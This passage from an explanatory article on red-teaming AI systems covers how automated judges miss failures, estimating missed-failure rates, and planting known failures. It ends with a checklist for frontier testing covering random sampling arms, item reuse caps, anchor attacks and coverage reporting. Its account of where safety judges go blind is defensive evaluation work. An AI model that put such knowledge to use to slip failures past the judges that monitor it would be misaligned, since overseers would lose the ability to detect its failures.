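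Having people check the flags is better. That means reading about 109 responses in this example, or about 11 for a random sample of 1,000. Checking removes the false alarms but doesn't recover the failures the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for a commercial AI agent that recognised only about a fifth of failure patterns. In one set of conversations it flagged nothing, and no formula can recover a failure rate from that.

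Reading unflagged responses helps only if failures are fairly common. Even if a tester read 500 of them and found no failures, the missed-failure rate could still be about 0.6%, six times the rate in the example. Adding known failures to the responses takes less work and measures how many the judge catches, although rare, real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones.

### A checklist for frontier testing

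- Set aside a random arm, such as 10% of the budget, for realistic requests. Fix its size before testing and have people check its flags.
- Cap the reuse of both items and tactics, as adaptive exams do for questions, and stop treating an item as a fresh test once developers have trained on it.
- Retain some easy and hard anchor items, give them repeatedly to every version of the target, and keep them out of training. Hard anchors should include attacks that always worked on an earlier version.
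- Recalibrate after each target update by measuring pass rates again. Recheck the judge's errors too, because a new version may fail in ways the judge doesn't recognise.
- Report coverage beside the attack success rate, giving both the share of listed techniques that the tester tried and the share that produced a failure.
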